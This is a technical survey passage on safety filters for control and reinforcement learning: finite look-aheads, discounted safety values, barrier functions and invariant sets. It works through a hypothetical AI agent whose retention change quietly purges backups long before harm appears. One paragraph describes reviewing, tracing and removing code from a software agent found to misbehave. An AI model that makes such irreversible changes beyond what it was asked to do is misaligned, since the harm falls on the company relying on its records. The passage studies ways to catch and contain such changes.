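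The shield in Goodall and Belardinelli's *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simulated 15 steps ahead with a learned model and used a learned estimate of later failures to extend the look-ahead to 30 steps. (The paper also gives 15 steps as the horizon of He and colleagues' shield, but that was the number of steps simulated to train the agent.) The same agent's violations during training fell from 427,476 without the shield to 10,936 with it in a kung fu game, but only from 167,933 to 132,147 in a racing game. Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent only once, so some of the variation between games may be due to chance.

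Recent systems still use finite look-aheads, but more flexibly. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) randomly samples many sequences of actions and counts one as safe if it avoids the failure set up to the horizon. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow an action if the agent can then stay safe for h steps with a high enough probability. Their shield doesn't account for the risk the agent has already taken, and the agent can reach states where no action is safe enough. In those states, the shield allows only the least dangerous actions and those close to them. Although this doesn't undo a purge, it is a better response than that of He and colleagues' shield, which picks an action at random.

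*Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2026) lengthens the horizon only when the controller predicts that drones will get in each other's way. Its safety proof holds for any horizon between a fixed minimum and maximum, so a wrong prediction can waste computation or bring drones closer together but can't invalidate the guarantee, which rests on separate assumptions.

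Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, describe eight seconds as an extended horizon. In their test, two cars approach each other on a road narrowed by a stranded vehicle, and one has to give way early. The race car and the insulin controllers described earlier used horizons between five seconds and two hours. These horizons are sensible for systems that soon show the results of an action, but they are not evidence that a filter can look 200 days ahead.

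### What a longer horizon costs

The amount of computation depends on the method. A shield that examines every path must check up to n^H of them, for n possible moves and H steps. With the 18 moves of an Atari controller, five steps give about 1.9 million paths and ten steps give 3.6 trillion. Giacobbe and Kroening's shield usually avoids most of this work by first trying the path the agent would otherwise take, but its worst case is the same.

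The recursion for the safety value avoids this growth because it computes one value per state and reuses it for every path through that state. Each additional step takes one more pass. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables give 10,000 states and ten give 10²⁰. Herbert and colleagues computed the safety value for an object with a position and a speed in about six seconds. A quadcopter with ten variables took 3.7 hours, even after they split its model into three smaller systems.

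Checking a long horizon is practical when the time steps are long and the model is small, as in the backup example. Of the five variables in the previous section's model, four take two values each and the fifth counts down the days until the purge from 7 to 0. That makes 128 combinations, or about 27,000 if the state also includes the date. Two hundred passes over those 27,000 states take about five million updates, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

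The other drawback of looking further ahead is model error. Thomas and colleagues explain that a learned model uses its own predictions as inputs for the next step, so a small mistake can lead to a situation unlike any in the training data, where the next prediction is worse. The look-ahead should exceed H*, but errors can build up with every additional step.

Goodall and Belardinelli show that a model can be used to estimate the probability of staying safe for n steps to within ε if its error at each step is at most ε/n. The error is the largest difference between the true and predicted probability of any event at the next step. With their settings, ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the model may be off by 0.003 per step. With the same ε, the limit falls to 0.00045 for 200 daily steps and about 0.00002 for 4,800 hourly steps. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a less accurate model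 could still do well if its errors cancel out or occur only in harmless situations. The number of simulated futures required does not grow with the horizon, so sampling avoids the rapid growth in the number of possible paths, but it still needs an accurate model.

Errors can also build up in the safety value. When a neural network learns the value at each step from its own estimate for the next step, an error at one step spreads to all the earlier ones. Feng and colleagues divide the horizon into shorter windows and train the last one first. They correct each window against simulated runs before using it to train the preceding one. In the test with the two cars, their controller succeeded in 99.7% of runs, compared with 2.5% and 3.5% for two earlier methods. This improves the calculation within a given model, but it can't correct errors in the model itself.

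An exact calculation over 200 days is easy for a small model of the archive, but its result is only as accurate as the model's rules. If the model leaves out a cleanup job that deletes old backups every 90 days, the calculation will wrongly show that the records are safe until the audit. A 30-day check run on day 0 would also have missed the job, but its guarantee would have covered only those 30 days.

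## Discounting later failures

Unlike a fixed horizon, a discount factor γ gives every future failure some weight, however late it comes. At γ = 0.99 with daily steps, a failure 10 days away has a weight of 0.90, and one 200 days away has a weight of 0.13. The guarantee that a discounted calculation can give about day 207 depends on where the weight enters the formula.

### Why learning needs a discount

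Without a time limit, the recursion for the safety value reads

V(x) = min { ℓ(x), max over actions, min over disturbances, of V(next state) }.

Suppose an archive has an intact backup that nothing will ever delete. Its margin is 1 and its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation becomes V = min{1, V}. The correct answer is V = 1, but 0.3 and −7 satisfy the equation too. Akametalu and colleagues point out that if no margin is lower than −L, assigning every state the same constant below −L also solves the equation.

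An analyst with an exact model can avoid the wrong answers by starting from V = ℓ. The 200-pass calculation for the archive starts this way, so it needs no discount. Learning is harder because a neural network starts from arbitrary values and corrects them from samples. Chen and colleagues warn that a state wrongly marked as unsafe can stay marked that way and make earlier states look unsafe too, because each update takes the worse of the current margin and the next estimate. They reduce the risk by starting the network from a value safer than any real margin.

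A discount removes the problem by making the update a *contraction*, meaning that each pass shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of guesses to at most γ times its previous size. The undiscounted update isn't a contraction, because guesses of 0.3 and −7 for the archive stay 7.3 apart forever. A contraction also lets an engineer start from the solution for an older model or a coarser grid, which Akametalu and colleagues do to save computation.

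### The average over episodes of random length

The most widely used discounted form comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*. In the sign convention used here it is

V(x) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(x) + γ·min { ℓ(x), V′ },

where V′ is the value of the next state under the best action and the worst disturbance. On the reading of γ as the probability that the episode continues, it ends now with probability 1 − γ, and then only the present margin counts. For a fixed course of events, V is therefore the average of the lowest margin over episodes of random length.

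Take an irrecoverable state whose margin stays at +1 until a failure with margin −1 after N steps. In the failure state itself, V₀ = −1. One step earlier,

V₁ = (1 − γ)·1 + γ·(−1) = 1 − 2γ.

If the value with N − 1 steps to go is 1 − 2γ^(N−1), then one step earlier it is

V_N = (1 − γ) + γ·(1 − 2γ^(N−1)) = 1 − 2γ^N.

This value should be negative for every N, because failure is certain. But it turns positive once γ^N drops below one half, when N exceeds ln 2/ln(1/γ). That threshold is about 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 693 steps at γ = 0.999.

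| Steps until a certain failure | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.81 | −0.98 |
| 50 | −0.21 | −0.90 |
| 100 | +0.27 | −0.81 |
| 200 | +0.73 | −0.64 |
| 700 | +1.00 | +0.01 |

In the backup example with a fixed audit date, the state on day 7 is 200 steps from failure. At γ = 0.99 its value is +0.73, so a filter that checks the sign accepts the state. The value first becomes negative on day 139, which is 132 days after the purge.

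The error comes from the same property that lets learning correct a wrong starting guess. Suppose a learner starts with a value of −1 for the archive whose backup is safe forever. After k passes the value is 1 − 2γ^k, so at γ = 0.99 the sign is correct after 69 passes. A real failure k steps away gives the same value, 1 − 2γ^k. A calculation that removes the influence of wrong starting guesses at this rate must therefore remove the influence of late failures equally fast.

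To give the day-7 state a negative value, γ must be at least about 0.9966. At that γ, reducing an error in the starting guess to a hundredth of its size takes about 1,350 passes, compared with 458 at γ = 0.99. Engineers often start training with a low γ and raise it gradually, but the resulting state values still depend on the final γ.

The result also depends on how the analyst scores failure. If the failure state has a margin of −b instead of −1, the value becomes 1 − (1 + b)γ^N. At γ = 0.99, a state ten steps from a mild violation (b = 0.1) already has a positive value. The day-7 state has a negative value only if b exceeds about 6.5, which is also the smallest sufficient penalty in the training method of Thomas and colleagues. Without a discount, the choice of b would not affect the sign of the value.

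The values can be in the right order even when their sign is wrong. On day 6, restoring the old setting leads to a value of 1, while leaving the short retention in place leads to 0.73. A controller that always takes the action with the highest value would restore the setting, if its estimates are accurate enough to distinguish the two values. A safety filter that steps in only when a value turns negative would not restore it, because both values are positive.

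Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine Fisac and colleagues' equation with a task reward so that one agent learns the task and its safety limits together. They report almost no violations at test time in simulated control tasks. They state that, as γ approaches 1, the safe set is the set of states with non-negative value. At any fixed γ below 1, the states with non-negative value can also include irrecoverable ones whose failures are far enough in the future.

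The distinction may hardly matter for fast systems. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learn a discounted safety value from recordings of extreme driving and use it to train a controller for slippery roads. In simulation and on a real vehicle, the controller reached its goal more often than the alternatives and kept larger safety margins. They describe the result as a finite-horizon safety set, which fits because discounting gives little weight to distant failures, much as a finite horizon ignores them, and an emergency manoeuvre is over in seconds.

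### Bounds on the set of irrecoverable states

A year before Fisac and colleagues, Akametalu and colleagues applied the discount differently. They first considered multiplying the margin at each time t by γ^t and taking the minimum. Their objection was that discounting should make a late event less likely to determine the minimum, whereas shrinking a positive margin makes it more likely. They therefore subtract the largest possible margin L before discounting, so that every term is zero or negative, and add it back afterwards:

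Z(x) = L + min over t of γ^t·(ℓ(x_t) − L),

again with the best actions and the worst disturbances. With margins of +1 and −1, L is 1, and a state N steps from certain failure has Z = 1 − 2γ^N, the same as before. Akametalu and colleagues don't treat the sign of Z as the boundary of the safe set, however. They derive one set that lies inside the true set of unsafe states and another that contains it.

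The inner set follows because discounting moves each term closer to zero, so Z is never lower than the undiscounted safety value. If Z is zero or negative, the undiscounted value is too. An alarm that goes off when Z ≤ 0 is therefore never false, but it misses some irrecoverable states.

The outer set requires an upper bound T̄ on the time to failure. If failure is unavoidable, then at some step t no later than T̄ the margin is at most zero. The term for that step is at most −L·γ^t, which gives

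Z ≤ L·(1 − γ^t) ≤ L·(1 − γ^T̄).

An analyst who rejects every state with Z at or below L·(1 − γ^T̄) will reject every state from which failure within T̄ steps is unavoidable. (The paper uses a bound on the time at which the margin is lowest, but a bound on the time to failure is enough for this argument.)

For the state on day 7, Z is 0.73. With a bound of 200 days, the threshold is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87, so the analyst rejects the state and catches the failure. With a bound of 60 days, the threshold is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.45, so the analyst accepts it. The method cannot detect that 60 days was too short. Like the look-ahead H* in Thomas and colleagues' work, the bound has to come from knowledge of the system.

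A high threshold can cause false alarms. With a threshold of 0.87, the analyst also rejects any state whose present margin is below 0.87, even if that margin never gets worse. This causes no false alarms in the backup example, where every margin is +1 or −1, but it would if the margins measured a distance. Raising γ to 0.9999 lowers the 200-day threshold to 0.02, but it then takes about 46,000 passes to reduce an error in the starting guess to a hundredth of its original size.

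Akametalu and colleagues tested the bounds on an object that had to stay within a 4-unit stretch of a line, with a speed of at most 3 and an acceleration of at most 2. They set the time bound to 2, which is long enough because the object can stop within 1.5 units of time. The true safe set lay between their two approximations, and a smaller discount brought the approximations closer together. Starting the calculation from zero everywhere instead of from the margins changed the result by only 0.0003.

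### Values whose sign is exact

Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so the minimum of γ^t·ℓ(x_t) has the right sign even though discounting distorts its size. Akametalu and colleagues had set this minimum aside, but later researchers returned to it.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, multiply the margin after time s by a weight of e^(γs), where γ is a growth rate, not a discount factor. At a rate of 1% per day, a failure 200 days away counts about 7.4 times as much as one today. They wanted a filter that lets a system approach the boundary of the safe set gradually, without the jerky interventions of a least restrictive filter. The sign of their value is exact for a chosen finite horizon but doesn't cover anything later. Because the weight grows, each step back in time magnifies errors in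 the next value, so the update is not a contraction.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, present their value as the one introduced by Choi and colleagues, but they reverse the exponent so that the weight shrinks. Translated to the problem of avoiding failure, and without disturbances, their value is

V(x) = max over ways of acting, min over t, of γ^t·ℓ(x_t).

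They prove that the update for this value is a contraction with a single solution. For a state N steps from certain failure, with margins of +1 and −1, the solution is −γ^N. With γ = 0.99, the value on day 7 is −0.13, which is correctly negative, while the equation of Fisac and colleagues gives +0.73.

With no time limit, a state that never leads to failure has a value of zero. For example, if the margin stays at 1 forever, the discounted margins are 1, γ, γ² and so on, and their infimum is 0. El-Hajj and colleagues state the condition for failure both as V ≤ 0 and as V < 0. Only V < 0 works here, because no state has a positive value and V ≤ 0 would therefore classify every state as unsafe. But V < 0 still misses states where failure is certain and the controller can postpone it without limit, as in the earlier example where it chooses the number of days until failure, because these states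 also have a value of zero.

A correct sign is useful only if the error in the estimate is smaller than the value. If the learned value can be off by ε, it may come out as zero or positive for any failure with γ^N ≤ ε, which means failures later than

ln(1/ε) / ln(1/γ)

steps. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 458 steps. In practice it is shorter, because the same error can push the value of a safe state down to −0.01. An analyst who wants no false alarms has to accept values down to that level, and can then be sure of catching only failures with γ^N above 2ε, or up to 389 steps. To separate the day-7 state from a safe one in this way, the error must stay below 0.067.

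With a finite horizon of T steps, the values of the two kinds of state are further apart. A state that stays safe throughout has a value of γ^T. At T = 200, a safe archive therefore has a value of +0.13, while the day-7 state has a value of −0.13. But the analyst then has to choose a horizon, so the limits of a fixed look-ahead apply again.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that drives at a constant one metre per second and must steer around a circular obstacle. The boundary a neural network learned closely matched one computed without a discount. With the settings in the paper, however, a car that can't avoid the obstacle hits it in less than a second, when the weight has fallen only to about 0.43. The test therefore supports the claim about the sign but provides little evidence about failures whose weight is close to zero.

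They also note that their proof covers the exact update and its approximation in small time steps, but not the neural network. When a network is fitted to its own earlier estimates, the update and the fitting together may no longer be a contraction, and whether they converge to the right answer is an open question. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result with a cost that accumulates along the path. The resulting value is also negative exactly for the states in the strict backward reachable tube.

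### Discounted probability of failure

When events involve chance, many methods estimate how likely failure is instead of how low the margin will fall. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses a *safety critic*, a network that predicts the discounted probability of failure under the agent's current policy. If τ is the number of steps until the first failure, the critic estimates the average E[γ^τ], where a run that never fails contributes zero. A low score can therefore mean that failure is unlikely or that it is far away, although Honari and colleagues describe the critic as estimating the likelihood of a future failure.

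A limit on this score does imply a limit on the probability of failure by a given time. Suppose E[γ^τ] is at most d. Every run that fails by step T contributes at least γ^T to the average, so

γ^T · P(failure by T) ≤ E[γ^τ] ≤ d,

and therefore

P(failure by T) ≤ d / γ^T.

For d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the probability of failure is at most 2.7% by step 100 and 7.5% by step 200. After step 458 the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the probability. A tighter bound can't be derived from d and γ alone, because a system with a 7.5% chance of failing at step 200 and no chance of failing at any other time just meets the limit d.

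Suppose the only intact copy is lost on day 7 and there is a 7% chance that someone will ask for the records, with any request coming on day 207. The state's score is 0.07 × 0.134, or about 0.009, which is within a limit of 0.01 even though the company has a 7% chance of being unable to answer a request. To promise on day 0 that the chance of failure by day 207 is at most 1%, the company would need a limit of 0.01 × 0.99²⁰⁷, or about 0.00125. It would then have the separate problem of showing from a finite number of runs that the score is that low.

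Honari and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction, assuming every irrecoverable state leads to failure within H* steps. A state t steps after the point of no return then has a score of at least γ^(H*−t). If H* is 200 and γ is 0.99, irrecoverable states score at least about 0.13, so any limit below 0.13 would catch them. If failure can take arbitrarily long, no positive limit is low enough to catch them all.

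Their agent multiplies positive rewards by a factor that falls as the score rises, so that risky actions earn less, instead of using a limit. In seven simulated robot tasks, it had considerably fewer violations than agents trained with six other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. This makes the critic a useful training signal, but the score still doesn't guarantee safety up to a particular date.

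The score also helps interpret a positive value in the equation of Fisac and colleagues when outcomes are random. Rao and colleagues use a version that averages the value of the next state over its possible outcomes. With margins of +1 and −1, the solution for a given way of acting is V = 1 − 2E[γ^τ], so V is positive whenever the score is below one half. Requiring only a positive value is therefore a very lenient test, even for immediate failures. A state with a 49% chance of failing at the next step and no later risk would have a value of +0.03.

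### Learning from more than one step at a time

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of discounting by changing how a network learns. Their method, λ-Reachability, estimates the lowest margin a robot will meet under its existing controller. It does not look for better actions. For each training example, it draws a random number of steps n from recorded behaviour, where λ is the probability of continuing after each step. The training target is

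min { ℓ(x_t), ℓ(x_(t+1)), …, ℓ(x_(t+n−1)), the network's estimate for x_(t+n) },

where the last term is included only with probability δ^n. Longer look-aheads therefore rely less on the network's own estimates.

In Fisac and colleagues' equation, γ controls both the stability of learning and the accuracy of the answer. Chen and colleagues control these separately, using two parameters, δ and λ. They prove that their update is a contraction for any δ below 1, and that its solution approaches the undiscounted value as λ approaches 1. They set both parameters to 0.99, which gives an average look-ahead of 100 steps, and capped the look-ahead at 200 steps.

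For comparison, the researchers trained a network on the equation of Fisac and colleagues, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. In simulation, a humanoid robot walked on flat or rough ground or dodged balls thrown at it. The researchers also pushed a real robot or threw balls at it. For each network, they measured what share of the time before a violation it gave warning, and what share of the states that led to a violation it classified as safe.

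| Test | Warning time, discounted baseline | Warning time, λ-Reachability | Failing states passed, discounted baseline | Failing states passed, λ-Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, flat ground | 22% | 99.98% | 49% | 0.21% |
| Simulated, rough ground | 22% | 98% | 60% | 6.5% |
| Simulated, thrown balls | 23% | 99% | 60% | 6.1% |
| Real robot, pushes | 62% | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 14% | 74% | 72% | 31% |

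The discount probably explains only a small part of the gap in simulation. Chen and colleagues also trained versions with smaller λ. At λ = 0, every look-ahead is one step. They describe this version as undiscounted, but with δ = 0.99 its average target is exactly the equation of Fisac and colleagues with γ = 0.99. The other versions can be solved in the same way for a state with margins of +1 until a failure of −1, if the cap on the look-ahead is ignored. The second column below gives the delay at which such a failure starts to receive a positive value after perfect training. The last two columns give the results on simulated flat ground.

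| Average look-ahead | Delay at which a certain failure looks safe | Warning time | Failing states passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (λ = 0) | 69 steps | 26% | 47% |
| 2 steps (λ = 0.5) | 70 steps | 57% | 32% |
| 20 steps (λ = 0.95) | 90 steps | 99.97% | 0.38% |
| 100 steps (λ = 0.99) | 167 steps | 99.98% | 0.21% |

Between the first two rows, the warning time more than doubles, although the limit set by the discount barely changes. A better explanation than the discount is that one-step learning had not finished. It carries information about a failure back one step at a time, and the training settings slowed it further. The next-state estimates came from a copy of the network that moved 5% of the way towards the current network after every ten training steps. Over 2,000 training steps, these updates add up to about ten full replacements, so a failure could influence states only about ten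 steps earlier.

Longer training might therefore have closed much of the gap. The baseline for the real robot trained for 10,000 steps and gave warning for 62% of the available time after pushes, although the data and the robot also differed. In the hardware tests, λ-Reachability also had the advantage of extra training terms, one of which directly rewarded a correct sign. Even the one-step version did better than the baseline in those tests, giving warning for 74% of the available time after pushes and 41% after throws.

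A longer look-ahead was not always better on the real robot. After pushes, an average look-ahead of 2 steps gave slightly more warning than one of 100 steps (84% against 81%). Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensor readings make a robot's distant future hard to predict, while a motion-capture system made a ball's flight easy to follow. They recommend matching the average look-ahead to the usual time to failure.

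The settings they used would still give too short a horizon for an onset delay of 200 steps. With λ and δ at 0.99 and no cap on the look-ahead, the value of a state N steps from failure is 1 − 2·0.99^N·(1 + 0.01N). On day 7 this is +0.20, closer to the truth than +0.73 but still positive. Cutting the cap from 200 steps to 50 hardly changed the results, so the simulated failures also came early.

The training data impose another limit. Chen and colleagues assume that a robot which is safe at the end of a recording stays safe afterwards, though they acknowledge that this may not hold in general. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that has regained its balance, but a 90-day recording of the archive would end with every service running and before anyone had asked for the records. All its states would count as safe, including those after the purge. No choice of λ can correct that unless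 some recordings continue until someone needs the records.

### Step length and calendar time

A discount factor applies per time step, so the same γ covers very different periods in systems with different step lengths. This table uses Fisac and colleagues' equation with γ = 0.99 for the failure 200 days after the purge.

| Length of a step | Delay at which a certain failure looks safe | Value on day 7 |
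|---|---|---|
| 1/50 of a second | 1.4 seconds | +1.00 |
| 1 hour | 2.9 days | +1.00 |
| 1 day | 69 days | +0.73 |
| 1 week | 16 months | −0.49 |

The first row matches the real humanoid's control rate. For a robot that falls within a second or so of a push, γ = 0.99 is sensible. In an hourly model of the archive, the same γ would give almost no weight to anything beyond a few weeks. With weekly steps, the failure still carries weight, but the model has only one decision between the agent's change and the purge.

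The discount over a given period stays the same when the step length changes if one starts from a rate r per unit of time, as Akametalu and colleagues do, and sets γ = e^(−r·Δt) for a step of length Δt. A daily factor of 0.99 corresponds to an hourly factor of 0.99^(1/24), or about 0.99958. El-Hajj and colleagues used a rate of 1 per second and steps of a tenth of a second, which gives a factor of about 0.905 per step.

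For AI agents, a step is often one action, and actions don't come at regular intervals. If an agent shortens the retention period and then does nothing until the audit, the harm is one step away. If it takes 1,000 actions a day in the meantime, the harm is about 200,000 steps away. With a fixed discount per action, the same change would get a strongly negative value in the first case and a value of almost +1 in the second.

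Discounting by the time elapsed between actions removes this difference, but the analyst must still choose a rate low enough to detect failures after the longest onset delay that matters. With Fisac and colleagues' equation and margins of +1 and −1, detecting a failure 200 days after the purge requires a rate below ln 2/200, or about 0.35% per day.

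## Guaranteeing safety for all time

A fixed horizon and a discount both limit how late a failure the analysis can detect, but an invariance proof has no such limit. It uses a controlled invariant set S, and the analyst only has to check that the controller can keep the system in S for one more step. By induction, that check covers every later step.

Membership in S gives the same guarantee on day 207 as on day 0, so the analyst doesn't need to know when the harm would occur.

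The vehicle in the earlier example can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, so at speed v it needs v²/4 metres to stop. Let S be the set of states in which the distance d to the wall is at least v²/4. On the edge of S, full braking reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance at the same rate. The vehicle therefore stays in S until it stops, and it can then remain in S by standing still.

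### The barrier condition

Engineers often describe S by a *barrier function* h, which is positive inside S, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when h is not falling at any point on the edge. The modern condition adds a controller and applies away from the edge too. In every state, some action must satisfy

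dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The left side is the rate at which h changes under that action. The function α increases with h, is zero when h is zero, and limits how fast h may fall. Far inside S, α(h) is large, so the system may move towards the edge. On the edge, α(h) is zero, so h may not fall at all.

For the vehicle, h = d − v²/4. If α(h) = h and the vehicle travels at 3 metres per second, the condition requires no braking until the wall is 5.25 metres away. At that speed, the vehicle must decelerate by at least 0.83 metres per second squared when the wall is 4 metres away, and must brake fully at 2.25 metres. A least restrictive filter would not intervene until the wall is 2.25 metres away.

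Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the version for systems that move in steps:

h(next state) − h(x) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α(h) may not exceed h. The next value is then at least h(x) − α(h(x)), which is never negative if x is in S. With α(h) = 0.1h, for example, each step preserves at least 90% of h. A safety filter can check each proposed action against this condition, which must hold for every possible disturbance.

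For an archive with a margin of 1 or −1, the condition only requires that an intact copy still exists tomorrow. The company can make the rule more gradual by setting h to the number of intact copies minus one. With α(h) = h/2, it may go from five copies to three in one step and from three to two, but never from two to one, so it always keeps a spare. The spare helps if the copies don't all fail together.

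Ames and colleagues also show that a controller obeying the continuous condition drives the system back towards S if noise pushes it out. This helps when a car drifts slightly over a lane marking, but not when an archive loses its last copy, because that loss can't be reversed.

### Finite plans with a safe end

A barrier function is hard to construct for a complicated system, and Schoellig and colleagues note that it generally covers only part of the viability kernel. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) avoids the need for a large invariant set by using a *predictive safety filter*. At each step, the filter searches for an N-step plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, that breaks no constraint, and that ends in a small set where a known controller can keep the system safe forever. For the vehicle, that set could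 contain the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall.

Once the filter finds such a plan and takes its first action, it always has a safe continuation. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it follows the remaining N − 1 steps of the old one and then switches to the known controller. A smaller N makes the filter reject more actions, because fewer states can reach the safe end within N steps, but it doesn't make the filter less safe. By contrast, a filter that only checks a fixed horizon approves more actions when the horizon is shorter.

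This argument assumes an exact model. For a model learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for errors that grow with each step of the plan, and the filter then keeps the system safe at all times with a chosen probability.

The 30-day check of the archive passed every day until day 177 because its plans could end in any state that was not yet a failure. A stricter check requires every plan to end with an intact copy and a retention setting that preserves it. If the short retention is still in place on day 6, leaving it alone means losing the copy on day 7, so no plan that starts this way can meet the requirement. The filter therefore restores the old setting on day 6, 201 days before the audit, and would do so even if it planned only one day ahead.

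The end set has to be invariant, however. If the old setting keeps backups for a year, someone must also be able to renew the copy before it expires. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) extends the method to systems that have already broken a constraint. It describes a recovery procedure that steers them back to states from which a normal plan exists. This is useful when a system can briefly exceed a limit and then return within it.

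### The assumptions after 200 days

An invariance proof has no time limit, but it holds only while its assumptions do. Those assumptions rarely change while a controller runs for a few minutes, but for the archive they must hold for more than half a year.

The analyst must know the complete state. For the archive, this requires a test restore. A successful test on day 0 is weak evidence that the archive can be restored on day 207, because storage can fail in between. So the company has to repeat the test and keep a second copy in case the first fails between tests.

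The model must remain correct. Herbert and colleagues recompute the safe set when a quadcopter's mass or the bounds on the wind change. In their examples, starting from the old solution was 1.6 times as fast as starting afresh, and they prove that the result never marks an unsafe state as safe. But someone has to notice the change first. Over 200 days a company might install a new version of its backup software, change cloud providers or add a cleanup job, and any of these can make the model wrong without triggering an alarm.

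The guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within their assumed bounds. Physics and weather records can provide a bound on wind speed, but a bound on what colleagues will do to a cloud account over seven months comes mostly from judgement, and a reorganisation or a new team can invalidate it.

Finally, the proof assumes that the controller can act at every step, so it no longer applies once the filter loses its permissions, the company closes the account or the agent's session ends. This assumption is much weaker if S contains only states that remain safe without further action.

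These conditions resemble what engineers call an *operational design domain*, the circumstances under which they expect a system to be safe. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of limits on an aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. An archive's list would include the software versions, the people allowed to delete backups and the date of the last test restore. Someone has to keep checking the list. If each day has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a change that breaks the proof, the probability that the proof still holds after 207 days is 0.999²⁰⁷, or about 81%.

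### A stopped agent is not a safe end state

A stopped car is a good end state because nothing happens afterwards. But if the company shuts down its agent on day 1, the backup system still purges the copy on day 7. Insulin already in the body likewise keeps working after the pump stops.

Schoellig and colleagues call a set *forward invariant* under a policy if a system that starts in the set stays there under that policy. An agent that may be switched off at any time needs an end set that is forward invariant under the policy of doing nothing. To test a state, the analyst removes all later interventions from the model and lets the other processes run. The archive passes under the old retention setting, provided that setting preserves the copy indefinitely, but fails as soon as the agent shortens retention.

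A filter that runs only on day 0 should apply this stricter test and block the change. It could also allow a temporary version that reverts on day 5 unless a person confirms it, which keeps the archive safe even if everyone forgets about the change.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers the same problem for an agent that writes software. The agent's code could reach a product after bad behaviour is detected but before the agent is shut down. The paper proposes reviewing all code before it can be deployed. If a problem is found later, engineers also trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline, remove it from every build and check it again. The equivalent for the archive is to review every setting the agent changed, which saves the records only if someone does it by day 6.

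### When no state is safe for all time

Disturbances can also accumulate faster than the controller can correct them. Suppose an administrator reviews changes to the company's settings in the order they arrive, at most 10 a day, and reverses the dangerous ones. Some changes do irreversible damage on the seventh day, as in the backup example, so each must be reviewed within six days. The backlog at the end of a day must therefore never exceed 60 changes.

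If agents and colleagues make up to 12 changes a day, the backlog can grow by 2 a day. It must be at most 58 today to stay within the limit for one more day, at most 56 to stay within it for two, and so on.

| Days the guarantee must cover | Largest safe backlog, up to 10 changes a day | Largest safe backlog, up to 12 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 31 or more | 60 | none |

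At 12 changes a day, the viability kernel is empty. A company with no backlog passes a 30-day check, but no starting state is safe for 31 days. A safety filter then cannot certify any action, including doing nothing. The same happens if the model puts no limit on changes per day, which is true of many models of random events.

*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) studies this effect in linear systems. If there is some number of steps for which no state can be kept safe, no controlled invariant set exists. The paper derives formulas for disturbance sizes that make such a set impossible, so an engineer can sometimes rule out a safety guarantee without computing the sets. Failure may still be unlikely when the kernel is empty. For example, if the company averages 8 changes a day, its backlog may stay short for years.

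*Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) shows the kernel shrinking in a model of dengue fever in Cali, Colombia. In the model, an authority uses insecticide to control mosquitoes and aims to keep the infected share of the population below 0.001% for 60 days. Many starting states that are safe with fixed infection rates become unsafe when the rates can vary, and more become unsafe when the range of variation doubles. The paper attributes the small kernel partly to its assumption that the rates can jump from one extreme to the other every day.

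A more realistic bound can restore the guarantee. Suppose the company still allows 12 changes on any one day but at most 70 in any seven consecutive days. The backlog can then never rise more than 10 above its starting level, so any starting backlog of up to 50 is safe forever. The model's state must include the number of changes on each recent day. The company can enforce much of this limit by capping its agents' changes, which brings part of the disturbance under its control.

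### Making recoverability the invariant

The strongest reply to both obstacles is for the company to prove that it can always restore its records. This is a more modest claim than that nobody will ever ask for a missing record. The invariant is that at least one tested, intact copy exists and will survive if nobody does anything.

On day 0, the filter checks whether the shorter retention period would delete a copy before another one has passed a test. The working copy is damaged, so it has either failed the test or never been tested, and the filter blocks the change. The filter doesn't need to predict who will ask for the records or when. It also makes slow reviews less dangerous, because an unreviewed change can waste storage but can't delete the last good copy.

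The company can't keep every old version forever with fixed storage, so it needs a rule for deleting copies. It could keep each copy until any damage would have shown. If it kept copies for only 30 days, it would still lose the records on day 30. Keeping them for more than 207 days would save the records, but to choose that period in advance, the company has to know how long damage can go unnoticed, much as the fixed-horizon methods need a bound on the time to failure. If 1% of the data changes each day, keeping every overwritten version for 207 days takes about twice as much space as the data itself.

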